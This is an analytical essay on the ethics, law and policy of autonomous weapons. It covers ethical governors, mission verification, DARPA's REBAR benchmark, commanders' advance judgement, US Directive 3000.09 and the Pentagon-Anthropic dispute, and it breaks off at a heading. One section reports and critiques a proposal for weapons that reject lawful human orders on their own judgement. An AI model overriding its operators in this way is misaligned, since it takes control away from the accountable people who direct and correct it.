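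The governor does need more questions settled in advance than a soldier does. Arkin and colleagues hold that a robot should use lethal force only where the mission's rules oblige it to, not wherever they permit it, because this makes it easier to establish who is responsible. A patrol leader may decide to spare the lone sentry at the empty depot. Before a robot could shoot any sentry, a commander would have to write an order that sentries must be attacked. The robot would then shoot this one too, unless somebody had included an exception for ceasefires or an operator stopped it in time.

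Converting permissions into obligations means answering Phelps's ethical question beforehand, for a whole class of targets. The robot does nothing unless an obligation applies, which guards against attacks in situations its designers did not foresee. But a robot obliged to attack a target will do so even if there is an unforeseen reason to spare that target.

The governor helps more with the moral question of how to attack. Its programmers cannot know which release point it will select, and it may well find a safer one than a pilot would in the same few seconds. But they decided what counts as harm and how to add it up, and the program cannot detect anything they left out. People who think a killer must act for the right reasons would object even if nothing were left out. Arkin does not try to satisfy them, because his argument concerns how many civilians die.

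### From governing shots to proving missions

The governor remained a research prototype. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor. Others have since developed related ideas.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, applies ethical limits to a whole mission, which it represents as a chart of goals. Three kinds of arrow lead from a goal: one for success, one for final failure, and one for when the vehicle recognises that it is about to breach an ethical constraint. For example, an unmanned boat might have the goal of disabling a suspected smuggler's vessel. If it detects people in the water, the third arrow might lead to a different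 goal, such as reporting their position and asking a commander for instructions.

Software then translates the chart into a logical language so that it can check the mission before launch. It can prove that the vehicles are capable of every goal, that at least one route through the chart could accomplish the mission, and that no route breaches a constraint. This is stronger assurance than a simulation gives, because a simulation covers only the routes somebody ran.

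The proof depends on assumptions, however. One is a property called "canIdentify", with which the mission's author declares that a vehicle can recognise a coming breach. The proof still succeeds if the boat cannot in fact tell a swimmer from a floating barrel. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The logical language also caused trouble because it treats anything unstated as unknown, not as false. A rule intended to limit the mission sometimes led the software to infer the existence of something that its authors had never included.

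### Robots that refuse orders

The governor can refuse to fire, but in 2021 the lawyers Grimal and Pollard proposed a wider power of refusal in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They suggest "robot rules of engagement" for a future machine that could reject orders from people. Several independent systems would each make one determination. The machine would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality, and would check whether a human flaw, such as revenge or self-preservation, had motivated the order. It should reject the order where human error was evident, even if the order complied with the law of armed conflict.

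Grimal and Pollard compare this to the system that lowers an aircraft's nose to prevent a stall. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning system of this kind led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max. They also argue that commanders' legal duty to take feasible precautions may come to include using such machines.

National rules on disobedience differ, so somebody would have to choose which ones to program. As Grimal and Pollard describe them, an American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and of use to the service. Their own test is stricter than the American rule, since it would reject some lawful orders. Rejecting orders that come from revenge is attractive, although inferring a motive from a short radio message seems harder than recognising a truck. Treating self-preservation as a flaw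 is stranger. A platoon leader who calls for fire support because his soldiers are about to die is trying to preserve himself and them, and US rules oblige commanders to defend their units, so there would have to be a very good reason for a machine to refuse him.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to measure how well autonomous systems keep to ethical limits. Its ASIMOV programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is for that use (DARPA, *ASIMOV*). DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). The programme lasts 24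 months and has two phases (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*).

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports the most recent results. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded it, and several of the team work for Kitware and Duality, which Duality AI (2025) had announced as partners in the ASIMOV programme. REBAR starts from five principles that an advisory board proposed for the Pentagon's use of AI, including that it be traceable and governable. The team broke these down into increasingly specific requirements, ending with 135 items that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

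Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone passes or fails it. A run's score is the difficulty of the easiest item the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of items passed. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes three items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with full confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest item, which raises its score to 50 but lowers the confidence figure to two thirds. The reasoning is that passing an easy item can certify only an easy level, but a buyer who looked only at the score could choose the worse drone.

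Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. They ran 215 configurations with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone classified bystanders and enemies well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in the easier configurations, and the team concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

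This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. The conditions the paper lists for engaging a target include the detector's confidence and repeated sightings from different angles, but nothing about bystanders. The experiment shows what may happen when a machine can recognise civilians but has no built-in rule to protect them, so it is not evidence against the ethical governor.

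REBAR's "ethical difficulty" is also partly a measure of visibility. In its example for detecting vehicles, difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from noon. Fog makes a truck harder to identify, but a soldier who could see the truck clearly might still find it hard to decide whether to destroy it when a family is next door.

### Values that resist coding, and rules that conflict

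Many terms in the law and the rules of engagement do not translate easily into code, as Schieman argued about "reasonable". The usual reply is to measure something that can stand in for the value. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, suggest measuring physical, economic or psychological harm to civilians separately. People would approve the measures before a simulation and choose from a few options afterwards, and the commander would personally assess any principle that nobody could measure. This is sensible for planning an attack, but it won't help a drone that is out of contact when a principle that can't be measured becomes relevant.

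Akay and colleagues also propose to calculate each measure's weight from how much it varies in the simulation. They write that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less, because they do little to distinguish the options. A commander might reasonably conclude instead that all the options are unacceptable. Akay and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a person has already built the importance of each measure into its scale.

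Even so, their first formula does not do what they intend. They say that a measure should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. But the formula makes the weight proportional to the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each action's share of the variance, and entropy is greatest when the shares are equal. With two possible actions, a measure whose variance splits 50–50 has an entropy of 1, while a 95–5 split gives about 0.29, so the measure that should count for less gets more than three times the weight. The error is fixable, but a commander who saw only the final ranking would be unlikely to spot it.

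Another way to deal with vague terms is to limit the mission. In an empty desert with only tanks to attack, "feasible precautions" require fewer judgements than in a town. Arkin calls this "bounded morality", and his case is much more plausible for missions of this kind. But a drone limited in this way cannot go to many of the places where soldiers kill civilians by mistake.

Rules can also conflict. The governor gives every prohibition priority over every obligation, and because it can always hold fire, it always has a permitted option. But not firing can be the worse choice. Suppose a truck bomb is heading for a crowded clinic, and every shot that would stop it would also break the clinic's windows. If the prohibition covers any damage to a medical building, the governor holds fire and the bomb kills the patients the rule was meant to protect. A designer could add an exception, but without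 careful limits the robot might treat every van near a clinic as a bomb. Two people could override the governor if they had time. A designer may still prefer the simple priority, accepting some deaths that a good soldier would have prevented in return for predictable behaviour.

### A choice that no program can always make correctly

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, raise a mathematical objection by constructing a choice between two actions that no program can always make correctly, even though one action is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has delivered software to control a railway switch, and a robot guard has the complete source code. The robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever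 send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If some program H could, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D would run for ever if H predicted that the program stops, and stop if H predicted that it runs for ever. When D is given its own text, whatever H predicts about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

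For any program B and input y, the engineer could write switch software that receives a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps, and directs the train onto the workers' track only if B has stopped by then. This software is safe if B never stops, but if B does stop, a long enough signal will cause a disaster. A robot that could always tell safe switch software from dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is true even though the switch software itself always finishes quickly.

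In the military version, drones land on self-driving vehicles to inspect their software and must use deadly force if the code is malicious. Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally and support a ban.

The proof is sound, but few engagements resemble the case it describes. The robot guard has to predict what an arbitrary program would do with infinitely many possible inputs. The drone above the cemetery only has to work through a short list of true-or-false statements and a short list of formulas, which any computer can do in a moment. The hard part is finding out whether the statements are true, and the halting problem has no bearing on that.

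The result also concerns being right every time. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and Arkin claims only that robots could do better than soldiers. The proof does not show that people would do better than machines, because Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could check the code correctly. A robot with a time limit could stop trying and take the safer course. If the railway guard did this, an innocent engineer might stay in custody, but a weapon that cannot reach an answer can often hold its fire.

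The proof matters more to those who have to check a weapon's software before they field it. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever fire when it should not. Engineers can avoid the problem by restricting the programs they write. Brutzman and colleagues gave up an earlier programming language partly for this reason, and they allow loops in a mission only with a time limit. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. With such a proof, a buyer could be confident that the governor would apply its constraints to the truck beside the farmhouse, but would still have to find out how often the classifier mistakes pipes for rockets.

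## The case that the commander answers before launch

Some lawyers and officers think that commanders answer Phelps's three questions before launch, when they choose where to use a weapon and make a few other decisions. The choice of place matters because a classifier that mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket launchers does little harm where there are no farms. On this view, the weapon only carries out a decision that a person has already made for a given area, period and class of target.

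### A decision with a condition attached

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) gives the legal version of this view. Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner formerly headed the Israeli military's international law department. They distinguish a person's decision to deploy a weapon with particular settings from the weapon's later selection of targets. Before launch, commanders have to judge how likely civilians are to be present and harmed, what military advantage to expect, and what the weapon can and cannot do in those surroundings. So people would often do much of the legal analysis even for a fully autonomous weapon. The same weapon could be lawful in an uninhabited desert and unlawful in a city.

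Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that planners take most precautions for an operation as a whole. The pilot or gunner who carries out one part often knows too little about the rest to tell whether those precautions still make sense.

The same reasoning can extend from law to ethics. In effect, the commander orders the weapon to attack if it finds an armoured vehicle in this area before noon. The weapon determines only whether that condition is met, which is a question of fact. The commander has already decided whether to attack armoured vehicles there, and how. But this works only if the condition includes everything that matters. This one doesn't cover a crew trying to surrender or a family sheltering behind the vehicle, so the commander has to choose a place and time that make both very unlikely.

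In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula gives an example of a commander deciding in advance how to attack. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops placed anti-aircraft weapons beside legally protected sites, knowing that his force would respect the law. He ordered his crews to use bombs without explosives, which could destroy the weapons without wrecking the sites. He expects autonomous weapons to extend this kind of precision, and thinks designers can build in appropriate human oversight. He does not rely on advance judgement alone, because he thinks programmers may also be able to write ethical rules into the weapon. His argument that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because by definition they can select targets is poor, since a weapon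 can select targets badly.

Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, turns this view into seven proposed principles in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under these principles, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill someone, and they cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then finish the sequence without supervision, within authorised limits of space and time. The sixth principle requires only that the weapon's selection of a target be "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Commanders must also act on any evidence that the weapon is not behaving as expected.

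The principles don't specify how large an area or how long a search a single decision can cover. A ten-minute search and a month-long one could both follow directly from a deliberate decision, although the commander would know far less about what the weapon might meet during the month-long search.

Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* points out that people are involved even earlier, when they design, build and program these weapons. But an engineer who trained a classifier two years ago knew nothing about this valley or who would be in it today. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control over a weapon's use. Defenders of advance judgement should agree, because their argument depends on a commander who knows the place and the weapon.

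### Advance control directives

S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive," in which a commander would record decisions before launching a machine that will be out of contact, or will act too fast or too slowly for a person to supervise it well. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

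Before signing the directive, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or speed up a submarine drone's long patrol, so that a person could follow each decision. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions and the legal obligations. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the machine must log. The team would have to plan for inaction too. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help people on a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position.

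A signature alone would not make the commander responsible. Devitt compares the commander to a patient, whose consent counts for little if the doctors left out important facts. If the staff tell her that a weapon rarely misidentifies vehicles but conceal that nobody has tested it in dust, she has not really accepted the risk of using it in a sandstorm.

Devitt also reports a wealth of evidence that medical directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. She replies that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for. That helps, but nobody is there to interpret the commander's instructions for a weapon that is out of contact. A doctor or relative interprets a care directive at the bedside and may realise that the patient never had this situation in mind. Patients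 also decide about their own bodies, whereas the commander decides for people in the search area who have not agreed to anything.

### Area, time and civilians: a worked example

Suppose enemy tanks are gathering in a desert valley to attack a town at dawn. The numbers in this example are invented. The commander sends a weapon to search 10 square kilometres for one hour and attack anything it classifies as an armoured vehicle. Her staff expect 0.02 civilian vehicles per square kilometre to enter the area each hour. In tests, the weapon mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones.

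If r is the rate of entry, A the area, T the time and q the share of civilian vehicles the weapon mistakes, and if it examines every vehicle that enters, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

r × A × T × q = 0.02 × 10 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.004

or one in every 250 missions like this. To save the town, the commander is willing to accept up to 0.01, or one in 100.

| Mission | Area (km²) | Hours | Civilian vehicles per km² per hour | Civilian vehicles expected | Mistaken attacks expected |
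|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Longer search | 10 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Larger area | 160 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 0.064 |
| A road reopens | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| All three changes | 160 | 4 | 0.2 | 128 | 2.56 |

Only the mission as planned stays within her limit. On the staff's original estimate, the search could last up to two and a half hours without exceeding that limit. With the road open, it could last only 15 minutes, even though the weapon would work exactly as before. If she had authorised two hours and the road reopened after the first, the second hour alone would add 0.04 expected mistaken attacks, four times the limit she had accepted for the whole mission.

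She could prevent this by keeping a link to the weapon, or by setting it to shut down after an hour. She could also have troops block the road. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, recommends controls on the environment as well as on the weapon's targets.

Her limit of 0.01 can also go out of date. If the enemy calls off the attack on the town, destroying the tanks matters less, and a risk that was acceptable at midnight may be too high by morning. A larger area might contain more tanks and so justify more risk. The 2% may also be wrong for this valley, since families fleeing on tractors could look more like armour than the cars in the test.

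The area in the third row is about the size a real weapon could search. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. According to CNAS, its tests succeeded, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search.

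*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, also calls for control over when, where and for how long weapons are used. *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), by US Army colonel R. Ryan Bell, argues for limits on time and area from the example of landmines, which can kill civilians long after a war has ended. A landmine is an extreme case of advance judgement because the decision to lay it stays in effect indefinitely.

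A launch can still be unlawful when the average risk is acceptable. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that users must ensure that every possible strike will comply with the law, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The law does not treat every honest mistake as a violation, so a risk of one in 250 does not necessarily rule out the launch. But if the commander knows that a school bus crosses the valley at eight each morning, the low average risk does not excuse her for leaving the weapon active at that time.

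### A class of targets and the people inside one

The calculation leaves out attacks in which the weapon identifies its target correctly. Colonel Campbell held his fire when Somali children were playing in abandoned tanks, which are the kind of object this weapon looks for. Even with a perfect classifier, the weapon would have recognised the tanks and attacked. The main objection to advance judgement is that deciding about armoured vehicles in a valley is different from deciding about the people inside a particular vehicle at the moment of attack.

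In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, turns this objection into a proposed legal rule that a person must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She argues that killing in war must be necessary, and whether it is depends on the circumstances. Even a soldier with a legal right to kill, she adds, must make a moral judgement about whether to use it. She calls temporal distance "the critical issue" and says most people would agree that there is no meaningful human involvement when a computer programmed months or years earlier does the killing.

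A gap of months or years between decision and attack is an easy case, but the commander in the example decided an hour ahead. O'Connell sets no maximum interval. She leaves it to treaty negotiators, suggests that it might vary with the target, and would allow more automation in defensive weapons such as Iron Dome. She is stricter in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), where she says that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made. She endorses four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: full awareness of the situation in the specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, time to deliberate, and the power to stop the attack. She accepts that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

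She also argues that a learning system may override the limits its programmers set. That would be a good reason not to launch a weapon that keeps learning in flight, because the machine that attacks would differ from the one the commander approved. The argument is weaker if the weapon's software stays fixed after testing and a separate component enforces its boundary.

The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack creates another difficulty. It applies if the problem "becomes apparent" (SIPRI 2021), which cannot happen if nobody is watching. Anderson and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous weapon would probably have to be able to break off an attack. But it would then need to recognise the reasons for doing so, and the machine would take over some of the judgement that the commander was supposed to have completed before launch.

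A defender can answer that commanders should send such weapons only where those reasons hardly ever arise. This is convincing for CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that sat on the deep ocean floor, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, because there were no civilian objects down there to hit. It is less convincing for a valley with a road through it, where civilians may be travelling.

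O'Connell's rule moves the human decision closer to the impact, but it may also lengthen the time between the last good look at the target and the impact. Anderson and colleagues note that a faster system leaves less time between identifying a target and striking it, and so less time for civilians to come near. If a crew has to identify a tank, report it and wait ten minutes for approval, the person who approves the strike may be relying on outdated information.

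### The comparison with artillery

Defenders of advance judgement point out that artillery and long-range missiles already separate the decision to fire from its effect, and that nobody regards them as inherently illegal. O'Connell accepts part of this comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Intercontinental missiles fly for many minutes and apparently cannot be stopped after launch, so she suggests that her rule might require states to fit them with a way to abort.

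The comparison with artillery works well for the delay between launch and impact, but less well for the choice of target. A gunner fires at a fixed place and can ask beforehand who is there. The commander of a searching weapon instead specifies a description, and the weapon strikes wherever it finds something that matches. She cannot examine the target in advance, because it may not have arrived yet.

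This difference is very small for some weapons. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own armoured target. It works best over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. A person has already chosen the group, and the munitions strike within seconds. CNAS observes that human approval of every strike would require 40 operators. The comparison with artillery holds almost completely here, but it is much weaker for LOCAAS, whose search area was more than 2,000 times as large and might not have contained any vehicle that a person had seen.

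The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s was somewhere in between. A crew fired it towards an enemy ship they had located, and if the ship was no longer there, the missile searched the area the ship could have reached. A ship travelling at 30 knots can move up to 10 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. After 40 minutes the circle is four times as large and may include many more ships that nobody meant to attack.

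A searching weapon can also be safer than artillery. A shell will hit its coordinates even if a bus has just stopped there, while a weapon looking for tanks may ignore the bus. CNAS warns that requiring constant supervision could drive commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons. This is a good argument for replacing an artillery barrage on the valley with a searching weapon, but not for sending one into places where commanders would have ruled out a barrage because they didn't know what was there.

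### When people must answer

Phelps and the defenders of advance judgement agree that people must answer the ethical and moral questions, but disagree about when. In Phelps's example of the child with a toy gun, somebody has to look at the child before the shot. A commander who answers in advance never sees the child, and can protect him only by keeping the weapon away from places where a child might carry something that looks like a gun. That rules out almost everywhere people live, so advance judgement does little to justify weapons that target individual people on foot.

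Phelps does seem to accept answers given in advance for some targets. If one of the net-carrying drones he recommends works without supervision, somebody must have decided beforehand that it may catch any unknown drone over the site. If it catches the wrong one, usually someone loses a drone. But a tank has a crew, and the commander in the example decides, up to an hour before the weapon finds them, whether they may be killed.

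## What governments, the Red Cross and AI companies require

Most official rules on autonomous weapons accept that a commander may decide before launch, within limits. The American, British and Australian rules take some version of this fourth view. The Red Cross accepts it for weapons that attack objects but would forbid machines from choosing people as targets, largely because it thinks no machine is entitled to make that choice. The AI company Anthropic refused to let its model run fully autonomous weapons because present systems are too unreliable, a reason close to Phelps's empirical claim. None of these rules relies solely on ethical limits coded into the weapon.

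### The American directive

US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which corrects news reports that claim it does. Phelps made the same mistake in writing that the Defense Department does not let machines make the decision to kill. The department had no such rule in 2021 and has published none since.

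The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, bans no class of weapon. It requires designers to build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it manually or approve each attack. A commander who studies a desert valley, chooses when to attack and launches a weapon that finds tanks on its own may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires.

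Even the department has described its policy as Phelps does. One of its officials told the Washington news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But "in the loop" usually means that a person selects the target, and the directive explicitly provides for weapons that select their own. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which is true but a much weaker claim.

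"Appropriate" is vague on purpose. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one. But the word does not settle difficult cases. Just Security imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if its attacks were unlawful.

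The directive leaves such problems to senior officials, who review most autonomous weapons one at a time. Three of them must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are in both groups. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs a new review.

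Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A supervised drone that catches other drones over a base, of the kind Phelps recommends, would probably be exempt. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon meant to kill people, but the reviewers can approve one, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

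Officials have not said publicly whether the United States has developed such weapons. Just Security takes the directive to mean that US forces currently lack authority to deploy offensive ones, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of these weapons through 2029, and now also requires the Pentagon to tell it about waivers.

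The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that ranks targets for an officer falls outside it, even if the officer approves each one within seconds. This exclusion matters more as AI moves into planning, because a program may do most of the target selection before any weapon is involved.

The department has struggled to supervise even the AI its guidelines cover. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible military use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed AI projects that included target recognition. Officials conceded that the department's projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always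 followed*). The quality of a review by senior officials depends on the testing and staff work they receive.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest published wording. If the Pentagon changes the directive, it must explain the change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

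The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It neither repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor orders its removal. A system is controllable if people can monitor and correct it, and steerable if they can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A weapon could meet both requirements without anyone having considered whether a particular attack should happen, so the new wording could supplement the old phrase but would be a poor replacement for it.

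Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He pointed out that the Pentagon had already announced an update, and he thought it sensible to revise policy as the technology changes. Shanahan, another former official quoted in the article, called the deadline tight.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, and an adversary that understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack. Gallego asked Hegseth to say by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in host countries, and whether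 the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

These objections concern reliability and alliances. Gallego does not argue that a machine could never be entitled to choose a target, and thorough testing would resolve much of what worries him in his letter. His concern about deliberate deception is the hardest to resolve, because testers can include only the tricks they think of.

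### The annual defence bill

Campaigners wanted Congress to put stricter rules into law. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI complained that the directive does not define its central phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive "with no vote in Congress". ARI proposed requiring a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to make a real judgment. This would have replaced the fourth view with something close to O'Connell's rule that a person must decide near the moment of impact.

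The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a milder course in its June draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added details the directive lacks. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon must collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also prohibited AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

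Small Wars Journal reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would turn the directive into law and so block the removal of people from the steps leading to an attack. The directive alone would not do this, because it allows people to leave those steps after launch. If read strictly, the Senate's additional requirement for supervision would rule out a weapon that keeps searching for targets after losing contact with its operator. But a weapon that merely allows supervision might meet the requirement even when nobody is watching.

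The House committee's shorter version mostly told the Pentagon to update its own policies. But it went further than the directive in one respect, by covering AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. This would have included the program that ranks targets for an officer.

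Negotiators then produced a compromise. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026, includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that destroy small drones, again the defensive kind that Phelps favours. The Senate committee's broader safeguards may not have survived the negotiations intact.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

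In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model Claude became widely used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and was reportedly used in the American operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might disapprove of some uses and restrict them. This account comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

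On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to relax many of its conditions but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then had the department designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, barred defence contractors from working with it, and allowed up to six months to switch to other products.

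Anthropic's argument about weapons was empirical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Good enough test results could in principle satisfy this objection, so it is much weaker than Phelps's "never". The dispute was also about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do in the future, because it is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

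The Pentagon's argument was about who is in charge, and the White House memorandum sets it out most fully. Voters give authority over the armed forces to civilian leaders, who pass it to commanders, so no company should be able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. The argument has considerable merit, since Anthropic is unelected and a platoon could die if its planning software stopped working during an operation.

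The argument works best against a supplier that switches off a model already in use. It is weaker against one that says beforehand what it will not sell, because the Pentagon can then buy from another company. The penalties also went beyond moving the Pentagon's business elsewhere, because they put pressure on Anthropic's dealings with other firms.

Under terms such as "any lawful use", a supplier can raise only the first of Phelps's three questions, by objecting that a use would be unlawful. Only the Pentagon may decide whether a lawful attack should happen, or should happen in a different way. Many of the existing limits, such as a ceiling on expected civilian deaths in the rules of engagement, are policy and not law, and so is much of the directive. If the Pentagon relaxed these policies, a supplier bound by such terms would have no grounds to object.

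A bomb manufacturer has to tell its customer how often the fuse fails, even though, as defenders of the arrangement can point out, it doesn't review target lists. Anthropic's claim about reliability is the same sort of information. It also bears on the legal question, because a commander cannot lawfully use a weapon without some idea of whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A supplier confined to the legal question may therefore still have a good deal to say. Under the Pentagon's terms, though, the customer decides whether the system is reliable enough.

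Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A federal court in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request to suspend them. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the second ruling undid the first. The dispute was continuing in June, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. By then the memorandum had made much of the Pentagon's position government policy. It told agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling their models, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

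### Britain and Australia

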